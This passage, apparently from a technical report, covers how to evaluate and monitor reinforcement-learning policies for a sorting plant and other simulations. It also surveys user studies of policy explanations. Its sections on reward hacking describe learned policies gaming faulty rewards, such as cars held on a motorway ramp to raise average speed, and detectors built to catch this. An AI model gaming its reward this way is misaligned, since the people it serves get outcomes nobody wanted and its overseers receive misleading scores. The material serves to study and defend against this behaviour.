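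For a policy without memory, we can run this test without a simulation by feeding the altered state to the network and reading off the probability of each action. These probabilities also reveal changes too small to alter the final choice. To see what happens afterwards, we have to run the simulator from both states with the same random inflow, so that any difference comes from the change we made. Déletang and colleagues' simulator can rewind an episode to any step, alter part of the state and continue from there with the same random seed.

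Changing one volume at a time can miss a dependence. If a policy empties X when either Y or Z is nearly full, and both are, lowering only one of them makes no difference. A plant with eleven containers and two presses has 13 inputs and 78 pairs of inputs, so someone has to guess which pairs are worth testing. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right hypotheses takes ingenuity and a lot of work, and that they don't know how to automate it.

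In another of their examples, a policy without memory saw a cue at the start of a corridor and had to turn the correct way at the end. It did so in about 98 per cent of episodes by walking along the wall on the correct side, so its position recorded the cue. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, it hardly ever turned the correct way. A plant policy could similarly use the level of a slow container as a clock for emptying a fast one. Changing the slow container's volume would reveal this.

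### Same behaviour, different networks

If two policies choose the same action in every state that occurs in the test, they have the same occupancy measure, the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Their plots will then differ only by chance, even if the networks work differently inside. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, studied such policies. The statistician Leo Breiman had used the term "Rashomon effect" in 2001 for models that fit the same data equally well but rely on different variables. Gross and colleagues apply it to policies that meet three conditions:

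- They learned from the same data.
- They produce exactly the same states and transitions, with the same probabilities, for a given task.
- They differ internally by a measure that the researcher chooses, such as a ranking of the inputs by their influence on the output.

Gross and colleagues computed an optimal policy for driving a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel, then trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, each from a different seed. A test of a few hundred episodes could have missed small differences, so they used a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and how likely each transition is. Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. Only 21 of those 82 had the same complete ranking of the ten inputs as another policy.

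The researchers then gave five of these policies more jobs than they had trained for. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

| Jobs | The five policies | Average of the five | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 6 | 100, 100, 50, 88, 100 per cent | 88 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 7 | 0, 100, 0, 18, 94 per cent | 42 per cent | 100 per cent |
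| 8 | 0, 23, 0, 0, 0 per cent | 5 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 9 or 10 | 0 for all | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |

An operator could not have known from the five-job test to pick the second policy rather than the third. With six or seven jobs, letting the five policies vote on each action was safer than picking one policy at random, but voting failed completely with eight.

Gross and colleagues also looked at a set of rules that allows any action at least one of the five policies would take. Some way of choosing among these actions completes all ten jobs with certainty. This is a best case, because the model checker found it with a complete model of the taxi's world. The result shows that at least one of the five policies always proposed a workable action, but it doesn't show how to tell which one.

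The study doesn't show that the rankings predict which policy will fail, and its policies were trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. In the Bochum experiments, policies from different seeds behaved so differently that exact matches seem unlikely. The practical concern there is that two policies could have curves too similar for the test to tell apart.

The remedy is to draw the same plots under changed conditions. In the plant, we could speed up one container's inflow, take a press out of service for half an hour or start with fuller containers. Varying one condition at a time helps. Déletang and colleagues trained a policy to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room, and it succeeded in almost 99 per cent of episodes with the reward there. When they moved the reward, success fell to 71 per cent in the west, 51 per cent in the east and 23 per cent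 in the north. An average over the whole room would have hidden this pattern.

We can also run several policies side by side and record where they disagree. This doesn't require knowing the right action, and each disagreement marks a state that a person should look at. But the policies can agree and still be wrong, since they may all share a fault from their training.

### When a high score is the warning

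So far, a "good" policy has meant one that earns a high reward. If the reward function is wrong, a policy can raise its score by doing something nobody wants, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies this in simulations, including one of a motorway with an on-ramp. A learned policy controls some of the cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. The designers want short journeys, but they reward the policy for a high average speed.

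Small networks learned to merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp. The average speed rose because the motorway traffic no longer had to make room, but the people on the ramp never arrived.

As a made-up example, suppose 18 cars are on the motorway and two are on the ramp. If the two merge, the motorway cars drive at 20 metres per second and the merging cars at 15, for an average speed of 19.5. If the two stay stopped on the ramp forever, the other 18 drive at 25, which saves each of those drivers ten seconds per kilometre, and the average across all 20 cars rises to 22.5.

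Pan and colleagues tried nine faulty reward functions in four simulations. In five cases, larger networks did worse on the true objective, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. Hacking can occur even when the faulty reward doesn't conflict with the true one most of the time. The two were positively correlated in most of the cases where hacking occurred, although not in the on-ramp case.

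A trajectory plot would show the car standing still, but the reward panel would look excellent, and nothing in the plot would mark a speed of zero as a mistake. The plant plots have the same weakness because their dashed lines come from the reward function. If someone had entered the wrong product size, a policy that emptied exactly on the lines would look perfect but leave material over every time. Plotting an outcome that the reward leaves out, such as each car's journey time or the number of finished bales, helps reveal these mistakes.

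### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

When nobody can measure the true outcome often enough, Pan and colleagues propose comparing the new policy with a *trusted* one, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily very good. They run the new policy and, every few steps, compute the probability that each policy assigns to each action in the current state. If the probabilities differ a lot, the trusted policy would probably have acted differently.

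They measured the difference between the two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, in two ways:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

$$H(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a\left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2.$$

The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the second is the Hellinger distance, in the form that Pan and colleagues use. For continuous actions, integrals replace the sums. Both are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the trusted policy empties a container with probability 10 per cent and the new one does so with probability 90 per cent, the divergence is 0.53 and the distance is 0.40.

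A policy's suspicion score is either the mean of these values over the steps or their range (the largest minus the smallest). Pan and colleagues judged the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50 per cent.

| Task and fault in the reward | Policies (bad ones) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
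|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, lane changes cost too little | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| On-ramp, speed counts only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| On-ramp, speed replaces journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Covid rules, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

For the policies that hold cars on the ramp, both means did little better than guessing. The range did better, perhaps because the policies differed strongly at only a few moments and a mean dilutes those differences. But the range did worst in three other tasks, so someone with a new task wouldn't know which score to use. The samples are also small, and one of the researchers decided which policies counted as bad.

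### Where the policy ends up

Comparing actions can fail because a small difference in actions may have large consequences. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a car on a road beside a cliff. A trusted policy never turns towards the edge, while a new one does so with a probability of 1 per cent at each step. The Hellinger distance between their action distributions on the road is only 0.005. Over 300 steps, however, the new policy has a 95 per cent chance of driving off the cliff, and the car spends an average of 68 per cent of the steps at the bottom, where the trusted policy never ends up.

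Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which include the states a policy reaches. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted occupancy measure of policy $\pi$, scaled so that it adds up to 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward on the same scale. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{safe}})|=\Big|\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big)R(s,a)\Big|\le\sum_{s,a}\big|\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big|.$$

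The right-hand side doesn't contain the reward, so the limit holds for any reward function, including the true one, which nobody has written down. A policy with nearly the same occupancy measure as the trusted one can't do much worse. A similar limit exists for differences in actions, but it is weaker by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99.

Nobody can list every state of a realistic simulation, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell which of the two policies a state and action came from. Its output estimates $\log(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{safe}})$, and the average over the new policy's steps gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the occupancy measures. They then divided each training run into ten segments and tested how well this divergence identified reward hacking, which they defined as scoring higher than the trusted policy on the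 faulty reward but lower on the true one.

| Simulation | AUROC, occupancy measures | AUROC, action distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| On-ramp traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Insulin dosing | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Pandemic rules | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Occupancy measures did better in all four, but only slightly in traffic, where comparing actions already worked well. This doesn't contradict the poor on-ramp result from 2022. Pan and colleagues compared finished networks of different sizes with a very small one, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared stages of training with an imitation of human driving.

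A simple version needs only an ECDF. We can plot the speed of the ramp cars at every step for both policies, and the curve for a policy that holds the cars on the ramp will start with a large jump at zero. In the plant, we would plot each container's volume at every step, including the steps when the policy waits. Each curve covers only one variable, so these plots can miss unusual combinations of variables that the second network might detect.

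A large distance is a reason to look more closely rather than proof of a fault, because a much better policy may also reach states that the trusted one never does. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, ran into this problem when they looked for a training penalty on the distance from a safe policy that would favour a truly better policy over both the safe one and a hacking one. They tried four small grid worlds with two distance measures and two ways of turning learned values into policies. In nine of the 16 combinations, no such penalty existed for any of ten seeds. The result doesn't carry over directly to detection, because a penalty also has to outweigh the extra reward from hacking.

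### Unusual sequences of actions

A more recent detector looks at the order of actions and needs no trusted policy, although it does need examples of normal behaviour. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, estimate from normal episodes how likely each action is after the two before it. For a new episode with $N$ actions, they compute the *perplexity*

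$$\mathrm{PPL}=2^{-\frac1N\sum_i\log_2P(a_i\mid a_{i-2},a_{i-1})}.$$

If every action had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. The detector flags an episode whose perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the normal average. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, 78 per cent of its alarms for the type of fault it targets were correct, and it caught 81 per cent of those faults.

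This detector could easily miss the car on the ramp. A stationary car repeats one action. If normal drivers who have braked twice brake again with a probability of, say, 0.9, the perplexity is only 1.1. The detector flags only high perplexity, so the episode would pass. A plant policy that never emptied anything could pass for the same reason. Flagging unusually low perplexity as well would help.

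Shihab and colleagues combine this detector with five others. Together, the six have a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 78 per cent and a detection rate of 82 per cent. Some of the others compare the training reward with the true objective, which may not be measured in practice. The experts found hacking in 21 per cent of the episodes. If it occurred in only 1 per cent, and the detectors had the same detection and false-alarm rates, about one alarm in eight would be correct.

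*IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function that would explain how training changed a language model's behaviour, then examines it for signs of reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known loopholes into text games, so that a program can determine with certainty whether a language model used one. A plant simulator could include a similar trap, such as a reward for emptying a certain container without producing a bale. The ECDF for that container would show whether the policy had learned to exploit the trap, but not whether the policy would find a loophole that nobody had planted.

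## Do these methods help people decide whether to deploy a policy?

Every policy makes some mistakes, and so does the handwritten rule it would replace, so finding a fault doesn't settle whether to deploy the policy. The person responsible for the plant has to judge how often each mistake will happen, how serious it will be and whether anyone can step in.

### What operators need to know

Policies can rank differently by cost than by reward. Suppose that starting the press costs €4, sending one leftover unit back costs €1 and an overflow costs €2,000. Policy A costs €60 over the 50 hours of the constructed example, Policy B €74 and Policy C €40, although all three earn a reward of 5.0. But Policy C lets a nearly full container wait for the press. If this caused an overflow in 2 per cent of episodes, Policy C's expected cost would rise to about €80, the highest of the three. Policy C is cheaper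 than Policy A only if it overflows in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes, assuming that Policy A never overflows. Showing that the rate is this low with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 episodes without an overflow, by the bound on failure rates given earlier.

Operators also need to know how much warning they would get. In the example with containers X and Y, the slack turned negative nine minutes before Y overflowed. An alarm at that moment would help only if someone could slow the inflow within nine minutes.

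Patel, Han and colleagues (2024) write in *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations* that network operators are often reluctant to use learned controllers because they find them hard to interpret, debug and trust. This is the researchers' own assessment; they didn't survey operators. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) name the same obstacle in healthcare, driving and finance in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

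Translating a network into readable rules doesn't always make it easy to understand. Patel and colleagues studied Gelato, a learned controller for live television streaming. An existing tool turned it into a decision tree with 195 decision points, and even a pruned version was ten levels deep. Their own tool, which describes each decision with 16 concepts such as "rapidly depleting buffer", predicted 98 per cent of Gelato's choices, compared with 94 per cent for the tree. These figures measure how well each explanation matches the controller, not whether an operator understands it.

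*AutoDOViz* (Weidele, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct account of what practitioners want. It reports interviews with six optimisation specialists, five of whom had more than 20 years of experience. The specialists wanted to test a solution on historical data and under several scenarios, replay its decisions, and use visualisations to find bottlenecks. A trajectory plot serves the last two purposes. However, the specialists built systems for clients, so their wishes may differ from those of the people who operate the systems.

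Weidele and colleagues tested their own software with 13 data scientists. Nearly all correctly read diagrams of how often a policy moved from one state to another. Eleven strongly agreed that seeing the separate parts of the reward made them more comfortable using a policy in production. But the tasks didn't include finding a fault, so we can't tell whether their comfort was justified.

### Do explanations lead people to the right answer?

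Researchers have proposed many ways to explain learned policies but have less often tested them with people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and lists visual analysis as one of four ways to explain a whole policy. An earlier survey found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four policies to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people from North America and the UK explanations of a policy's decisions and asked which of the four goals it was pursuing. The researchers knew the right answers, and guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time. Each person answered four questions for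 each of four kinds of explanation and rated their confidence in every answer.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video of the policy in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| A chart and description of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| A description of its next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
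| An image marking the parts of the screen that influenced it most | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

The last two columns combine "confident" and "very confident". Across all four kinds, participants were confident in 859 of 1,600 answers. They got 38 per cent of those right and 31 per cent of the others, so confidence was a poor guide to correctness.

The video worked best. It is also the most similar to a trajectory plot, because it shows a stretch of behaviour. The reward chart helped mainly with the goal of losing a life, which participants identified about half the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could recognise it from the sign alone. For the other three goals, their accuracy with the chart was close to chance. The reward panel in the plant plots has the same weakness.

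Participants' opinions of an explanation were no better a guide to their accuracy than their confidence was. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding of the video at 3.56 and of the next-action description at 3.50, although they were right almost twice as often with the video. Plant managers who ask operators whether a plot is clear will therefore not learn whether the operators read it correctly. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the survey confusing. Identifying a goal in a game is also a different task from finding a fault in a plant.

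Earlier evidence for visual explanations rested mostly on such opinions. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) compared a visual tool with written explanations of a simulated taxi's decisions. All ten computer science students in the study preferred the visual tool, and several gave up on the written explanations. Three HIV researchers who used the visual tool to examine a policy for choosing drugs also found it easier to understand. But the students decided for themselves when they had understood an explanation, and nobody checked whether they were right.

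*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool that lets a user describe a situation and then plays recorded clips that match. In a driving simulation, for example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. In one of the paper's two user studies, thirteen graduate students looked for faulty behaviour using either this tool or a fixed selection of clips. Those who used the tool did better, though the groups were too small to estimate how much such a tool helps. The result still favours letting operators choose which moments to look at, such as every time a container was nearly full while the press was busy.

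A limited search of papers from 2025 onwards found no study that tested trajectory plots or ECDFs with operators. Such a test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could show operators plots of several policies, some sound and some with known faults, and ask which they would deploy. A second group would see only the accumulated rewards. The results of Towers and colleagues suggest also recording operators' confidence, since an operator who confidently misreads a plot may do more harm than one who has no plot.

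### Would the same faults occur in the real plant?

Even an operator who reads every plot correctly learns only how the policy behaves in the simulator. Policies can succeed as often in a simulator as in reality but fail in different ways. People often judge simulators by comparing these success rates, which, like accumulated reward, don't show what kinds of failures occurred.

In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) compared robot policies' success rates in a simulator with their success rates on a real robot. The simulator is a neural network that generates the video a robot's cameras would record. They ran seven policies for clearing a table from 36 or 37 starting positions each, using the same positions in the simulator and on the real robot. People who didn't know which videos were real judged whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and put it in the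 right place. The two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.929, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

The researchers then sorted the runs by the first criterion the robot failed and checked whether each simulated run ended the same way as its real counterpart.

| Outcome on the real robot | Simulated runs with the same outcome |
|---|---|
| Didn't follow the instruction | 61% |
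| Failed to lift the object | 80% |
| Failed to place the object | 31% |
| No failure | 53% |
| Average of the four | 56% |

An engineer using this simulator to study placing failures would have seen fewer than a third of them end as they did in reality. The two measures can also rank simulators differently, as they did for two older ones. Cosmos-Predict 2.5 had a higher correlation with real success rates than Ctrl-World on both the familiar task and a new one, but it reproduced the right outcome in 38 per cent of cases on average, against 45 per cent for Ctrl-World.

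Some of the mismatch may be chance, because a robot could also fail in different ways in two real runs from the same position. Matching every run is also a stricter test than most operators need. If 30 of 100 real runs and 30 of 100 simulated runs fail at placing, the simulator correctly shows how often the policy makes that mistake, even if the individual runs differ. A simulator that generates video can go wrong in ways that a simple plant model can't, so these percentages don't apply to ContainerGym.

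ContainerGym's simplifications can also hide mistakes. In a real plant, sensors could still report material in a container the policy has just emptied, and the policy could then ask to empty it again. ContainerGym would rarely show this mistake because it models sensor errors as real changes in volume.

If the plant already runs on a handwritten rule, we can check the simulator before relying on it by running the same rule there and comparing the emptying volumes, blocked requests and waiting times with the plant's records. Large differences would suggest that the simulator is inaccurate, since the rule is the same in both. We can then feed recorded sensor readings to the learned policy, without letting it control anything, to see how it reacts to real noise. This doesn't show what its choices would lead to, because the recorded volumes depend on what the old rule did.

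### An order of work

The methods build on each other, so it makes sense to use them in a fixed order.

1. Log every test episode inside the simulator, separately from the training program's own log. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines errors in the connection between the two that raise no warning. On a task with a swinging pendulum, checking whether the policy had learned enough caught one of 21 such faults when up to 10 per cent of the values were wrong, and only nine when every value was wrong. A record kept on the simulator's side caught faults in the training program's log.

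2. Plot a typical episode and the worst ones. Two people should read them separately and write down what they think is wrong before they compare notes, because feeling sure is weak evidence of being right.

3. Draw an ECDF for each container with its confidence band and the usual counts beside it, and run more episodes if the band is too wide to settle a suspected fault.

4. Run control tests that change one thing at a time, such as giving every container its own press. *EAST* (2026) does this for robots in a detailed simulation, where it can alter what the policy observes, or the action it sends, and leave everything else as it was. In the plant, we could add five units to one sensor's reading without changing the real volume. If the policy then empties that container about five units too early, we know how it would respond to this sensor fault.

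5. Compare the policy with a simple rule, using the same starting volumes and the same random inflow for both. A difficult episode is then difficult for both, and much of the noise cancels. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, this takes about a fifth as many episodes as a comparison with separate inflows.

6. Set a limit for each type of mistake, then test the policy on new episodes that played no part in the earlier steps.

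The limits could look like this, with made-up values:

| Mistake | What to count | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | Episodes with an overflow | Upper confidence bound below 1% |
| Premature emptying | Early emptyings when no other container needs the press | 5% of emptyings in such moments |
| Wrong amounts | Leftover units | 3 per 100 units emptied |
| Overloading the press | Share of time spent in collisions | No more than under the handwritten rule |

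With separate limits, good results on one measure can't make up for a fault on another. Policy B leaves over 10 of every 100 units, so it would fail the third limit however much reward it earned. Whoever sets the limits should base them on the plant's costs and write them down before seeing the final test results, to avoid the temptation to adjust them to fit a favourite policy.

The plant doesn't have to reject a policy that fails a limit. If the policy fails only the last limit, the plant could add the program that predicts collisions. The final test then has to cover the policy and the program together, because the program also changes the emptying volumes. If the handwritten rule and every learned policy overload the press, the plant's layout may be the cause. *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning* points out that sorting plants rarely change their layout once built, even when data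 reveal a serious bottleneck.

### Monitoring after deployment

A policy that passes every test can still meet conditions that nobody simulated. Agia (2026) argues in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that more training data won't entirely prevent this for robots, because everyday surroundings vary without limit. He therefore uses two monitors for two kinds of failure.

The first monitor looks for erratic behaviour. The robot's policy predicts a sequence of actions, carries out the first few and then predicts again, so successive predictions overlap. If they differ greatly for the same moments, the monitor raises an alarm. Its threshold is set using successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure. The second monitor is a model that watches the video and judges whether the robot is making progress, which catches a robot that has stopped working without behaving erratically.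 Together they detected more than 97 per cent of failures in simulated and real tests.

That figure doesn't include false alarms, which can make a monitor useless. A plant policy that decides once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day. If a monitor wrongly objects to one decision in a thousand, operators will get about ten false alarms a week, and they may start to ignore the real ones.

The plant policy chooses one action at a time, so the check on overlapping predictions doesn't apply to it directly. But the plant's operators can also separate urgent problems from slow ones. Negative slack should trigger an immediate alarm, while a tendency to empty too early can wait for a weekly review.

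For the weekly review, counting a particular mistake works better than redrawing the whole ECDF. A container that takes five hours to fill gives about 34 emptyings a week. Even if they are independent, the confidence band extends 0.23 above and below the curve, so a policy that starts emptying a fifth of its loads too early could stay inside the band. If the tests found that 2 per cent of emptyings were early, we would expect fewer than one early emptying a week, but this policy would produce about seven. At the 2 per cent rate, the probability of seven or more in a week is less than one in 100,000.

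The records from the plant can also help improve the policy. In *ARMADA* (2025), a monitor checks during each run whether a robot has already failed, and a person can take over. The system repeatedly adds the recorded runs and human corrections to its training data and retrains the policy. Each retraining produces a different policy, so a plant that did the same would have to repeat the tests before every update.
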